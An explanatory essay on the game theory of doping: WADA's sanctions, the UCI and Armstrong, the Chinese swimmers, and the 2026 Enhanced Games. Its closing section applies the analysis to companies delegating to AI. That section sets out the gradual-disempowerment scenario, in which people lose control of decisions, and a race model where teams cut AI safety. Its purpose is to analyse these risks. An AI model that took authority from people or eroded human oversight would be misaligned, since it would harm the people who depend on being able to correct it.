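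WADA imposed a broader four-year sanction in December 2019, after finding that somebody had deleted and altered data from the Moscow laboratory before WADA received it. Russia could not use its flag or anthem at major events, host new ones or send government officials to them. Russia's anti-doping agency challenged the sanction, and in December 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cut it to two years. The arbitrators agreed that the agency had broken the rules, and said the shorter period did not excuse the Russian authorities. But they also considered whether the penalty was proportionate, and wanted to encourage the next generation of Russian athletes to compete clean.

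There is a good argument for leniency, since a young Russian swimmer had no control over what officials did to the data. As a deterrent to those officials, however, the reduced sanction looks weak. Russians competed in Tokyo in 2021 under the initials of their Olympic committee and won about 70 medals, more than Russia had won in Rio. The state lost its flag and anthem for two years but kept most of the success it had wanted in the first place. (The Russian Olympic Committee's more recent suspension, which the IOC provisionally lifted in 2026, according to Lund and Grohmann (2026), in *IOC defends Russian Olympic Committee reinstatement*, arose from the war in Ukraine and not from doping.)

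### Why organisers may prefer weak tests

Even officials who aren't corrupt and don't care about national glory may avoid catching dopers. *Nobody's Innocent* (Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp, 2016) adds fans to the usual game-theory model of athletes and testers. An athlete decides whether to dope, an organiser decides whether to test seriously, and the fans then decide whether to keep supporting the sport. "Fans" here includes sponsors and broadcasters, and "organiser" includes federations and anti-doping agencies. The fans find out about doping only if the organiser catches somebody.

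In the paper's example, the athlete and the organiser receive the following payoffs, with the athlete's first:

| | Organiser tests | Organiser doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| **Athlete dopes, fans always stay** | 2, 8 | 7, 5 |
| **Athlete dopes, fans leave after a scandal** | 1, 4 | 7, 5 |
| **Athlete stays clean** | 8, 6 | 5, 7 |

If the fans always stay, this is the inspection game described earlier, and athletes dope a quarter of the time.

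If fans leave after a scandal, the organiser's payoff from catching a doper falls from 8 to 4. The organiser is then better off not testing, whatever the athletes do. The athletes realise this and dope. They get 7 and the organiser gets 5, compared with 8 and 6 in a clean sport with testing. Fans who leave a sport because they hate doping can therefore cause more of it. Harsher bans make no difference, because nobody gets caught.

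Buechel and colleagues also consider fans who suspect that a lack of scandals may just mean a lack of tests. In their example, doping falls from 100 to 59 percent with such fans, still far above the 25 percent with fans who never leave.

There is some evidence that fans and sponsors react this way. The share of German viewers watching the Tour de France on public television fell from 13 percent in 2008 to about 9 percent in 2009, after a series of scandals, and the broadcaster later dropped the race. Phonak and Gerolsteiner stopped sponsoring cycling teams after their riders tested positive. A federation that saw this could reasonably conclude that catching its stars would cost it broadcasting and sponsorship money.

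The best remedy in the model is to let the public see how seriously each sport tests, so that fans can reward sports for testing instead of punishing them for what the tests find. If there is even a one in four chance that fans will leave a sport that doesn't test, the organiser does better by testing and athletes do better by staying clean. Buechel and colleagues suggest that an independent body could rate sports on their anti-doping work. But this works only if fans care about the rating, and the prestige of Mr. Olympia suggests that many bodybuilding fans wouldn't.

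### How cycling's federation treated Armstrong

The UCI had a great deal to lose from a scandal involving Lance Armstrong. According to Marty and colleagues, its leaders saw him as the perfect person to lead cycling's recovery from the Festina affair. He had beaten cancer, and as an American he could open up a new continent for the sport.

The commission found many examples of UCI leaders "defending" or "protecting" Armstrong despite strong reasons to suspect that he was doping. In 1999, the UCI accepted a backdated prescription from him, which let him avoid a penalty. It didn't single him out for extra tests, and it still supported him publicly in 2012, when it threatened to challenge USADA's authority over his case. It also let him return to racing in January 2009, 13 days before its rules allowed and against the advice of its own staff. That same day, Armstrong told the UCI's president,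 Pat McQuaid, that he would ride in the Tour of Ireland, a race run by people McQuaid knew. The commission found no direct evidence of a deal.

In 2005, the French newspaper *L'Équipe* reported that Armstrong's samples from the 1999 Tour contained EPO. The UCI commissioned a lawyer, Emile Vrijman, to investigate, but restricted him to questions of procedure while telling the public otherwise. UCI staff and Armstrong's representatives helped draft his report. The UCI never acknowledged this help, and Marty and colleagues concluded that the UCI had never intended the report to be independent.

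The UCI also accepted money from Armstrong, who gave it $25,000 for anti-doping work in 2002 and later paid for a testing machine. Critics alleged that the first payment had bought the UCI's silence about a positive test at the 2001 Tour de Suisse. Laboratory reports showed that three of his five samples were suspicious but none was positive, and the commission found no evidence of bribery.

Armstrong may not have needed to bribe anyone. The UCI wanted cycling to grow and look clean, and exposing its biggest star would have hurt both aims. Marty and colleagues blame a system in which the president could do almost anything unchallenged, and an anti-doping policy designed more to look tough than to work. They don't believe the UCI's leaders knowingly allowed dopers to keep competing.

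The UCI's later reforms don't fit the simplest version of the model by Buechel and colleagues. From 2006 or 2007, the UCI began trying to catch cheats, although scandals were driving sponsors and broadcasters away. One likely reason is that it could no longer prevent scandals by not testing, because police had raided teams and suppliers and former riders were talking about doping.

The model can allow for the possibility that police may expose doping the organiser ignored, and that fans then leave. In the paper's example, an organiser that hasn't tested gets a payoff of 1 if fans leave a doped sport, compared with 4 if it catches the dopers itself. Once the chance of outside exposure passes 25 percent, the organiser does better to test. Police and journalists can therefore improve a federation's testing even if they catch few athletes.

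Sports bodies don't always welcome such help. In 2020, after the Russian scandal, the United States passed the Rodchenkov Act, which lets it prosecute people of any nationality who take part in doping conspiracies. According to Newsday, WADA objected to the law, and the IOC suggested in 2024 that investigations under it could cost Salt Lake City the 2034 Winter Olympics. The IOC might be right to worry about one country policing everyone else's athletes, but threatening to take away the Games also discourages the kind of outside investigation that exposed Festina.

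### The 23 Chinese swimmers

WADA has faced similar suspicions since 2024. In January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug, at a national competition. Cottier's *Investigation Report* (2024) counts 28 positives among 60 tests. The China Anti-Doping Agency (CHINADA) decided that the swimmers had swallowed the drug by accident, probably in their hotel restaurant, and recorded no violations. WADA could have appealed but didn't, and neither did the world swimming federation. Several of the swimmers won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. The public learned of the tests only in April 2024, from the *New York Times* and ARD.

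WADA says it had no case for an appeal. The swimmers came from different clubs and provinces, the amounts were too small to improve performance, and investigators had found traces of the drug in the hotel kitchen. The competition wasn't an Olympic qualifier, according to a WADA fact sheet (2024). To win, WADA would have had to persuade the court that contamination was not the more likely explanation. Its general counsel says in Swimming World's *WADA-Appointed Independent Prosecutor Exonerates WADA in Chinese Doping Case* that outside lawyers expected WADA to lose.

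WADA's critics reply that accidental contamination didn't excuse the secrecy. USADA's *Response to WADA's Flawed FAQ Document* argues that the rules required CHINADA to record violations, announce them and disqualify the swimmers' results even if the drug came from the kitchen. Tygart told NBC Sports that USADA had done this in every contamination case it had proved. The agency also doubts that the swimmers' stay in one hotel points to contamination, since athletes who live together may also dope together.

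WADA appointed a Swiss prosecutor, Eric Cottier, to review its handling of the Chinese swimmers' positive tests. He found no bias towards China and thought the decision not to appeal was reasonable. But ABC News' *Lawyer says Chinese doping case handled 'reasonably'* reports that he called WADA's silence about the breaches of procedure "curious". The Chinese authorities had taken on proving the swimmers' innocence, which the rules leave to athletes. WADA's own chief scientist doubted that a few micrograms of the drug in a kitchen could explain so many positive tests, but accepted the explanation because he couldn't rule it out. Cottier also found no formal document recording the decision not to appeal, only long email chains.

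WADA chose Cottier and wrote the two questions he had to answer, so Tygart wants neutral parties to choose the investigator and set the scope of a new inquiry. The Vrijman affair shows why scope matters. But Cottier had much more freedom than Vrijman. He hired his own experts, including specialists who checked whether WADA had given him all its files, and he criticised WADA openly.

WADA has the better argument about the appeal, because it had little reason to go to court if it expected to lose. Its silence is harder to defend, because an announcement in 2021 would have let rivals and scientists question the kitchen theory while the evidence was fresh. It would also have helped the swimmers if they were innocent, since they now have to live with a suspicion that nobody can resolve. Cottier's task was to judge WADA's conduct, so his findings don't establish how the drug got into the swimmers'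 bodies.

### Who pays for WADA

The United States has refused to pay its WADA dues since 2024, under both President Biden and President Trump. It now owes $11.4 million, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). A law that Trump signed in February 2026 withholds further payment until outside auditors and anti-doping experts have examined the agency. In Newsday, Tygart calls an independent audit a "very reasonable" request and says WADA's leaders left the country no other option.

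WADA replies that it already has enough audits. In eNCA's *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues*, WADA lists a yearly audit of its accounts by PwC, a risk and audit committee, and an internal auditor. It also warns that there would be "chaos" if every government attached conditions to its dues.

WADA's existing audits don't fully answer the American demand, because an accountant who approves its books hasn't checked whether it handled 23 positive tests properly. But if a government can stop paying whenever it dislikes a decision, WADA will find it harder to rule against the countries that pay most. Russia could have used the same tactic in 2016. An audit that many governments agreed on, with its terms fixed in advance, would avoid much of this problem.

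The missing money matters because the Olympic movement matches what governments pay. The American dues for 2026 were almost $4 million, or about 8 percent of WADA's budget for the year. If WADA lost the matching money as well, the gap would be about 15 percent of the budget. Russia also owes money, though it says sanctions have blocked its attempts to pay. Carveth (2026) reports in *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* that WADA has already cut some of its research funding for 2026 and that its risk committee considers finances its biggest risk. Even so, in November WADA's board approved a budget of $56.3 million for 2027, an increase of 8.5 percent.

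Paying gives governments a say in how WADA works. Its executive committee is made up of representatives of governments and sports bodies, plus five independent members, including the chair, according to FrancsJeux (2025). The United States lost its seat in January 2025 because it hadn't paid. WADA needs the cooperation of the governments and sports bodies on the committee, but it may also have to investigate them.

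From January 2027, WADA will reduce one conflict of interest by barring the host country's anti-doping agency from planning tests or choosing whom to test at the Olympics and Paralympics. The agency's staff will also face limits on testing their own country's athletes. WADA's president, Witold Bańka, says in Xinhua's *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (2026) that athletes deserve the same treatment as their rivals from the host country. WADA's executive committee approved the change unanimously, over American objections. USADA will be the first agency the rule affects at an Olympics, because Los Angeles hosts the next Games in 2028. Russia's conduct as host at Sochi justifies the rule whether or not anyone suspects USADA of bias. But national agencies will still do much of the testing between Games.

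At the November board meeting, Bańka said that WADA would never eliminate doping, just as the police will never eliminate crime. He is probably right, but sports bodies still need to treat a protected star or a powerful country's team like everyone else, because otherwise athletes who follow the rules lose to athletes whose officials break them.

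## The 2026 Enhanced Games: competition with the ban removed

If athletes evade drug bans and officials don't always want to enforce them, a sport could try allowing drugs instead. The Enhanced Games, held in Las Vegas on 24 May 2026, let athletes openly take drugs that the World Anti-Doping Agency bans, as long as US regulators had approved them as medicines and doctors supervised their use. The organisers predicted several world records. Only one athlete beat a record, and three of the winners said they were drug-free.

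### The case for allowing drugs

Supporters and critics of the Games still argue over *Why we should allow performance enhancing drugs in sport* (Savulescu, Foddy and Clayton, 2004). Savulescu and Foddy repeated the case in *Why we should allow performance enhancement in sport*, their 2006 submission to a British parliamentary committee. They say the ban has failed, because testers reach only 10 to 15 percent of athletes, and that it hurts honest athletes most, because they lose to cheats. They also think the ban makes doping more dangerous, because athletes look for black-market drugs that tests will miss, whether or not those drugs are safe, and nobody monitors their health.

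Some evidence supports this last point. *Current anti-doping policy* (Kayser, Mauron and Miah, 2007) reports that when laboratories learned to detect injections of nandrolone, a steroid with relatively few side effects, athletes switched to pills that leave the body faster but do more harm. Haugen's model does not account for this harmful effect of testing because it treats the damage to an athlete's health as fixed.

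Savulescu and Foddy also find the current rules inconsistent. An athlete may sleep in a low-oxygen tent that costs about $7,000 and raises his haematocrit, the proportion of red cells in his blood, but he may not get the same effect from EPO at about $122 a month. The Finnish skier Eero Mäntyranta, a champion in the 1960s, was born with a mutation that gave him 40 to 50 percent more red blood cells than average. Savulescu and Foddy would judge a method by how dangerous it is rather than by whether it involves a drug.

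They would keep some restrictions. They propose developing safer drugs, concentrating detection on the most dangerous ones, and testing athletes' health. A sport could bar anyone with a haematocrit above 50 percent, whatever the cause, and check athletes' hearts and joints. Smith and Stewart (2015), in *Why the war on drugs in sport will never be won*, add that a harm-reduction policy would put athletes' welfare ahead of a sport's reputation.

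The organisers of the Enhanced Games make a bolder version of the argument. According to Bangor University's *The Enhanced Games set out to transform sport* (2026), the founder, Aron D'Souza, presented drug use as a matter of individual freedom. Hu and colleagues quote him as saying that "the Olympics will never be clean until there is an Enhanced Games". This resembles the case for separate leagues in bodybuilding and powerlifting. A separate event would make the Olympics clean only if athletes who dope preferred to compete in Las Vegas, and the first Games had just 42 competitors.

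In the earlier example of two equal athletes, each expects 15 under a weak ban that both break. If the drug is legal, nobody gets punished and each expects 35, or 45 if doctors cut the damage to health from 15 to 5. A ban that works is still better, because each then expects 50. The case for legalising a drug therefore depends on how badly the ban is failing.

### Why a safe limit still needs testing

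Even if a sport allows drugs, the prize goes to whoever finishes first, so athletes have a reason to take more than their rivals. Suppose a sport allows only the moderate dose from the earlier cycling example. Two athletes who obey the rule expect a payoff of 35 each, but either could get 60 by secretly taking the heavy dose, which guarantees a win but does more harm.

With a penalty of 200, the chance of catching a heavy user has to exceed 12.5 percent to deter heavy doses. A total ban needs 17.5 percent, so allowing moderate doses would reduce the testing required but not eliminate it. Good medical care could make cheating more attractive. If doctors reduce the heavy dose's harm to health from 40 to 25, the required chance of detection rises to 20 percent.

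Savulescu and Foddy admit that some athletes would still cheat with unsafe drugs, but they expect the cheats' advantage to shrink. They are right that there is little to worry about if it shrinks enough. In the example, the extra winnings would equal the extra harm if a heavy dose beat a moderate one only 75 percent of the time. They would also like drugs that work no better in huge doses. These would solve the problem completely, but someone would first have to develop them.

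Health tests would work better for some drugs than others. Testers can measure haematocrit on the morning of a race, although cyclists treated their sport's 50 percent limit as a target. Steroids damage the heart over years, so a scan may detect the damage only after it has happened.

Hu, Papamichalopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *After the enhanced games*, argue that a competition that permits drugs still has to regulate them. Officials no longer ask whether an athlete has taken a drug, but they have to decide which drugs, doses and combinations are acceptable and check that athletes comply. Wiesing (2011), in *Should performance-enhancing drugs in sport be legalized under medical supervision?*, makes a similar objection and warns that athletes, including children, would have to take avoidable health risks to compete.

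Savulescu and Foddy reply that offering an athlete a safe drug is no more coercive than offering him prize money. That is reasonable if the drug is safe. But if it does some harm, an athlete who would prefer that nobody took it has lost the option of a clean contest. Demas (2026), in *Watching risk*, says that such an athlete must either accept the risk or lose his place to those who do.

### The event in Las Vegas

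The Games consisted of short swimming races, sprints and weightlifting. Winners received $250,000, with a $1 million bonus for beating a world record, and the total prize fund was $25 million. *Enhanced Games Announces Swimming Events and Prize Money Format* (Folsom, 2026) reports that every competitor would earn something. Some athletes also received a salary, and one Bulgarian competitor called his "life changing" (The National, *Enhanced Games athletes arrive in Abu Dhabi to prepare for competition*, 2026). He said the Games made everyone equal, because Bulgarians don't have the facilities, coaches or doctors that Americans and Australians have.

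Before the event, athletes trained in Abu Dhabi, where doctors monitored them at a hospital as part of a clinical study. Muller (2026), in *Enhanced Games*, reports that 38 of the 42 competitors took banned drugs under medical supervision over eight weeks. The company's own figures cover a 12-week period. SwimSwam's *Enhanced Games Releases PED Usage Data Ahead of Inaugural Competition* gives the full list:

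| Drug | Share of enhanced athletes who used it |
|---|---|
| Testosterone | 91% |
| Growth hormone | 79% |
| Stimulants | 62% |
| Metabolic modulators, mostly taken alongside steroids | 50% |
| EPO | 41% |
| Other anabolic steroids | 29% |
| Hormonal support | 5% |

About 62 percent used at least three drugs and half used at least four, according to Endurance Sportswire's *Inside the Enhanced Games doping test* (2026). The 41 percent figure for EPO is surprising because EPO mainly helps endurance and the Games had no endurance events. Some athletes may have hoped it would help them train harder. The company didn't publish doses, and Demas points out that the drugs individual competitors took were often not public either.

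In the last event of the night, the Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev swam the 50 metres freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the world record that the Australian Cameron McEvoy had set in March. He wore a polyurethane suit that swimming's world federation bans. *Inside the Enhanced Games* (Farrant, 2026) reports social media claims that the clock stopped before Gkolomeev touched the wall, which the organisers dismissed as "completely unfounded internet drivel". Britain's Ben Proud, who had taken several drugs, came within 0.05 seconds of the record in the 50 metres butterfly and called it "frustrating".

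Three winners said they were drug-free: Fred Kerley in the men's 100 metres, Tristan Evelyn in the women's 100 metres, and the swimmer Hunter Armstrong in the men's 50 metres backstroke. Evelyn said her victory "proves that winning takes more than chemistry". Kerley had predicted that Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds would get "destroyed", but he won in 9.97, much slower than his own best of 9.76.

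### What the results show about the drugs

Hu, Papamichalopoulos and colleagues stress that the Games were not a controlled experiment. Nobody randomly assigned athletes to take drugs or stay clean, and the enhanced athletes took different combinations of drugs. The three drug-free winners may simply have been better than their rivals. For example, a sprinter who would have run 10.20 seconds clean, and whom drugs made 2 percent faster, would have finished in 10.00, still behind Kerley.

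Gkolomeev's time is also hard to interpret. Farrant reports that people believe the drugs and the suit can each improve performance by about 2 percent. Gkolomeev beat the record by only a third of one percent, so even a small benefit from the suit could account for the whole margin. He was 32 and had competed at four Olympics without winning a medal, so something probably helped him, but one swim can't show how much was due to the drugs.

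Personal bests are more informative than wins because they compare athletes with their own past performances. Front Office Sports' *Clean Athletes Stole the Show at the Enhanced Games* (2026) counts 13 personal bests. Reason's *The Enhanced Games Proved Enhancement Works But Youth Works Better* (2026) notes that many of the older enhanced athletes did better than their younger selves, which suggests that drugs may have offset some of the effects of aging. But these athletes also had a salary, a long training camp and the chance of a large prize, any of which could have made them faster.

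The shortage of records counts against D'Souza's prediction that a few months of supervised drug use would produce a wave of them. It doesn't show that the drugs are useless, because a few dozen willing athletes were trying to beat the best performance by anyone.

### What is known about the athletes' health

The clinical study, ASCEND001, could eventually provide better evidence on safety. Its registry entry, *Impact of Medically Supervised Performance-Enhancing Substances (PES) on Elite Athletes*, describes up to 25 weeks of drug use followed by five years of monitoring. The study mainly measures how many participants suffer side effects from the drugs and how many stop taking them as a result.

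Of the 42 athletes due to compete, 36 were in the study. Days before the Games, the company Enhanced (2026) announced that the drug-taking phase had finished. Guido Pieles, who chairs its medical commission, says in Marathon Handbook's *Nine in Ten Enhanced Games Athletes Used Testosterone* that he is "very pleased with the results and the overall health picture". But the figures released at that point covered only which drugs athletes took and left out their effects. In late October, Hu, Papamichalopoulos and colleagues described the study's design but found no evidence in it yet of safety or effectiveness.

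Even if none of the 36 athletes had a serious reaction, the true risk could still be as high as 8 percent. If they faced the same risk of sudden cardiac death as competitive male bodybuilders for all five years, the chance of seeing even one such death would be only 6 percent. Enrolling 60 people, as planned, would help only slightly.

The study could still detect changes in the heart or blood that happen before serious illness. Researchers would also know what each athlete took during the study, unlike in most earlier studies of steroid users. Vecchiato and colleagues therefore see the Games as a research opportunity, although they call them a "high-risk observational setting" and not a demonstration that such drug use is safe.

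The study's sponsor is part of the company that runs the Games and sells many of the same drugs to the public, so it has a stake in the result, as did the cycling officials who hoped Armstrong was clean. Independent researchers would need access to the full data, including data on athletes who drop out, before anyone could rely on a favourable finding.

### Whether athletes felt pressure to dope

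Thirty-eight of the 42 athletes took drugs, but this is poor evidence of pressure from rivals, because many presumably came for the chance to take them. The four who abstained weren't at an obvious disadvantage, since three of them won. The Olympic ban on doping probably discouraged them from taking drugs, even though the Enhanced Games allowed it. Demas says the drug-free winners wanted to remain eligible for the Olympics, and Kerley said he intended to compete at the 2028 Games in Los Angeles.

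The prizes also differed from those in most sports. A record was worth four times as much as a win. An athlete chasing a fixed time has a reason to take drugs even if all his rivals are clean, but his bigger dose doesn't make that time harder for them to beat. The prizes for winning created the usual pressure to keep up with rivals' doping, though the guaranteed money made losing less costly.

The Games lasted one evening in Las Vegas, so they did not really test the race to the bottom, in which athletes push each other towards larger doses. Researchers would need to know what the same athletes took over several seasons. The rules also left the incentive in place, because an athlete could still gain by secretly taking more than his doctors prescribed. Hu, Papamichalopoulos and colleagues report that the company acknowledges in its filings that it has limited ability to verify what athletes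 use outside the supervised programme. If the Games became a regular competition on which athletes' careers depended, the athletes' decision would probably shift from whether to take drugs to how much to take.

The Enhanced Games could also attract athletes from conventional sport. In *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games*, Stewart (2026) reports Armstrong's claim that eight national-team swimmers, including world champions and Olympic gold medallists, asked him how to enter the next Games. The swimmers may have wanted the money rather than the drugs, since Armstrong won without doping.

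### The company after the Games

The Games brought in sponsors but lost a lot of money. Front Office Sports' *Enhanced Games Parent Company Posts $62M Loss After Debut Event* (2026) reports a second-quarter loss of $61.9 million on revenue of $17.7 million. The company's shares closed at $9.70 on 8 May, the day it went public, and had fallen to $1.68 by the time of the report. In September, Enhanced Group (2026) announced that its board had approved merging every ten shares into one.

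The company describes the Games as a "customer acquisition engine" for its medical business, which sells supplements and prescription drugs. *We watched the first Enhanced Games live in Las Vegas* (Dowling and Thurston, 2026) describes the event as closer to a marketing campaign than a sporting contest, with an invited crowd of influencers and potential investors. This could weaken the race to the bottom, because a company that mainly wants publicity doesn't need athletes to compete for places every week. But the need for good publicity also gives the company a reason to play down any harm.

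In November, the company agreed to buy about 77 percent of DEAG, a European concert and festival business. *Enhanced Group Bets on Live Entertainment With Deal for 77% Stake* (Edgeman, 2026) reports that the company plans a smaller Games in 2027, lasting three hours instead of six, with fewer athletes, lower prizes and a sports budget of about $20 million. Its chief executive, Maximilian Martin, expects the sports and consumer businesses to break even that year.

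The study meant to show whether supervised doping is safe should monitor the athletes' health until 2031, but it depends on a sponsor that may not last that long. According to Quartr's *Enhanced Group*, the company had $19.6 million in cash at the end of June, after losing $78.4 million in six months. It has since arranged to raise more.

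## Organizations that delegate to AI under competitive pressure

A company or government agency deciding how much to rely on AI can face much the same choice as an athlete deciding whether to dope. Its managers may know that it is risky to let an AI system make decisions or take actions that staff used to handle, because the system could make serious mistakes that nobody notices in time. But if rivals delegate to AI and become faster and cheaper, an organization that keeps people in charge may lose customers or funding to them.

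People who build AI describe their own industry this way. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement warning that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this "the classic prisoner's dilemma".

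The employees were writing about automated AI development, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This kind of delegation is already extensive. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. AI companies are not typical, though. A hospital or a bank isn't racing to build the most powerful technology in the world, so it may be under much less pressure to delegate.

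The terms of the doping game translate roughly as follows:

| | Athlete who dopes | Company that delegates to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Prize** | Medals, money, a place on a team | Customers, investment, survival |
| **Private cost** | Damage to health | Losses from the AI's mistakes, dependence on it |
| **Detection** | Drug tests, blood profiles | Audits and outside evaluators, where they exist |
| **Penalty** | Bans, lost results | Fines, lawsuits or an order to stop, where the law allows them |
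| **Enforcer** | WADA, federations, leagues | Regulators and courts, with no common code like WADA's |

Companies that delegate to AI, like athletes who dope, stand to win a prize and risk harm to themselves, but they face much less enforcement. Sports ban doping and athletes hide it, whereas delegating to AI is mostly legal and companies often boast about it. Rivals can therefore see that a company uses AI, just as anyone could see which hockey players wore no helmet. They can't easily see how carefully its staff check the AI's work, which may affect the risk more.

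### How people could lose control of decisions

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that competition could push people out of most important decisions even if no AI system tries to seize power. As AI gets better at choosing investments and managing supplies, companies come under pressure to give it authority as well as routine tasks. Companies that insist on strict human oversight are slower and may become uncompetitive.

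Other incentives also encourage companies to delegate work to AI. A company can copy an AI system for the cost of computing power, while a human expert takes years to train, so investors prefer companies that rely on AI. Employers also have to meet minimum wage and safety standards and pay payroll taxes for people, but few equivalent rules apply to AI. Once people expect AI to take over a kind of work, they have less reason to learn it.

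The loss of skills could make delegation to AI harder to reverse than doping. The hearts of short-term steroid users recovered within months, but a company that has dismissed its experts may have nobody left who can take the work back.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from individual companies to economies and governments, which they think serve people's interests partly because they need people's work. If AI does the work, people lose the wages that let them influence what companies produce, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. In their milder scenario, people stay fairly rich but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In the worst one, AI outbids them for land and energy, and they struggle to afford necessities. The researchers propose some ways to slow this down but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for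 stopping it.

This argument is about incentives, and much of it concerns AI systems more capable than those of early 2025. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also assume that human oversight costs a company more than it saves. If human checks catch enough expensive mistakes, competition will preserve oversight, because companies that drop it will lose to those that keep it.

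Cyclists in the 1990s could see that riders they used to beat were suddenly faster, but a company that loses customers to a rival with more AI can't be sure whether the AI was the reason or the rival had a better product. It might copy the rival anyway, just as athletes took growth hormone despite weak evidence that it worked.

### When delegation leaves everyone worse off

Doping mostly changes who wins, but delegating to AI can also make services cheaper or better, so companies may be better off when they all delegate.

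Suppose two equal companies compete for a market worth 100, and a company that delegates takes the whole market from one that doesn't. Delegation also saves a company v in costs, whatever its rival does, and exposes it to AI failures with an expected cost of k. Each company expects 50 if neither delegates, and 50 + v − k if both do. Delegating is the dominant strategy as long as k is less than 50 + v. But the situation is a prisoner's dilemma only if k is also greater than v, because otherwise both companies do at least as well as they would if neither delegated.

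| Savings (v) | Cost of AI failures (k) | Harm each company does to outsiders | Each company expects if both delegate | Total effect on companies and outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 0 | 30 | −40 |
| 40 | 30 | 0 | 60 | +20 |
| 40 | 30 | 25 | 60 | −30 |

When the savings are only 10, the companies are like two doped athletes. Each would vote for a rule against delegation, but neither will stop delegating on its own. When the savings are 40 and delegation hurts nobody else, a rule would only do harm.

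With savings of 40 and harm to outsiders, both companies gain while delegation as a whole does more harm than good. An athlete who takes EPO mainly endangers himself, but an AI system that wrongly refuses loans or leaks medical records hurts people who never entered the contest. Competitors have no reason to ask for a rule in this case, so it has to come from outside. An agreement like the one between baseball's owners and players wouldn't be enough, because the people who need protection aren't at the table. (The table leaves out customers, who may gain from lower prices.)

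Haugen doubts that ordinary businesses face such a dilemma, because it arises only when the prize is more than twice the cost of competing for it, which he reads as a return of over 100 percent. Such returns are rare in competitive markets, apart from businesses like oil and drug cartels. He does expect them in music and film, and among people who make a living on social media, where a few earn a great deal and most earn little.

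Haugen's condition excludes fewer cases than he thinks. It depends on how much a company gains by outdoing its rival, compared with the cost of doing so. A company with thin profit margins can still lose most of its customers to a slightly cheaper rival, so the condition is easy to meet if adopting AI is also cheap. But he is right that the pressure depends on the size of the prize, and a small advantage wins few customers for a local accountant. The stakes for companies building AI are much closer to those at the top of a sport. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI.

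Haugen also warns that ending a prisoner's dilemma can hurt everyone outside it. In his example, taken from a textbook, Iran and Iraq each produce either 2 or 4 units of oil. If both produce 2, the price is $25 and they earn $46 and $42. But each earns more by producing 4, whatever the other does, so both produce 4. The price then falls to $10, and they earn only $32 and $24. An agreement to produce less would raise both countries' earnings, but everyone who buys oil would pay more. AI companies that agreed to slow down together might hurt their customers in a similar way. Sport largely avoids this problem because a clean race is about as exciting as a doped one.

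### What rivals know about each other

For athletes with a sense of fair play, convincing evidence that rivals are clean makes it easier to stay clean. But in *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a race to build powerful AI and found that teams usually take more risks when they know more about how capable every team is.

Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum of μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and any disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, so when e is 1, losing to a successful rival is as bad as a disaster.

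Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 2. If neither team knows its own skill or the other's, both take every precaution. A team that cut its safety by one percentage point would raise its chance of winning by half a point. But because it already wins half the time, it would also raise its chance of causing a disaster by half a point, so it would gain nothing.

If each team learns its own skill, it sets its safety level, s, at half that skill. A team with a skill of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 25 percent, because it will probably lose anyway and has little to protect by being careful. The overall chance of disaster is one in three. If the teams also learn each other's skill, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, so with a lead of 0.25 its safety level is again 25 percent. Across all possible pairs of teams, the chance of disaster rises to 42 percent.

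The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for other cases:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum skill (μ) | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Less hostile teams are safer, and five teams are more dangerous than two. When μ is low, skill differs little between teams, so cutting precautions is a good way to win and every figure is high. The last row is also an exception to the pattern, because full information is safer there than knowing only one's own skill. In every case, teams are safest when they know nobody's skill.

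Every team in the model knows exactly how its precautions affect the chance of disaster, and only skill may be unknown. These results therefore don't mean that people are safer if they don't understand the dangers of AI. An athlete who knows the risks of EPO and has seen his rivals' race times is in a similar position to a team that knows its rivals' skill.

The model's race is more dangerous than many real ones because it assumes that one team wins everything, precautions always slow a team down, and nobody checks what the teams are doing. Auditors who showed each team its rivals' precautions, and punished any team that cut them, would change the teams' incentives. The model still gives evaluators a reason to be careful about what they publish. They could announce whether a company's safeguards are adequate without revealing how capable its newest system is. But Armstrong and colleagues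 note that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to trust each other and reach an agreement.

### Competitors who ask for common rules

Like the White Sox players who wanted penalties for everyone, some people at AI companies want limits that would bind their own employers. The July statement, whose signatories included senior executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the request as preparation for a slowdown "if it ever becomes necessary". The signatories did not ask for an immediate stop or pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

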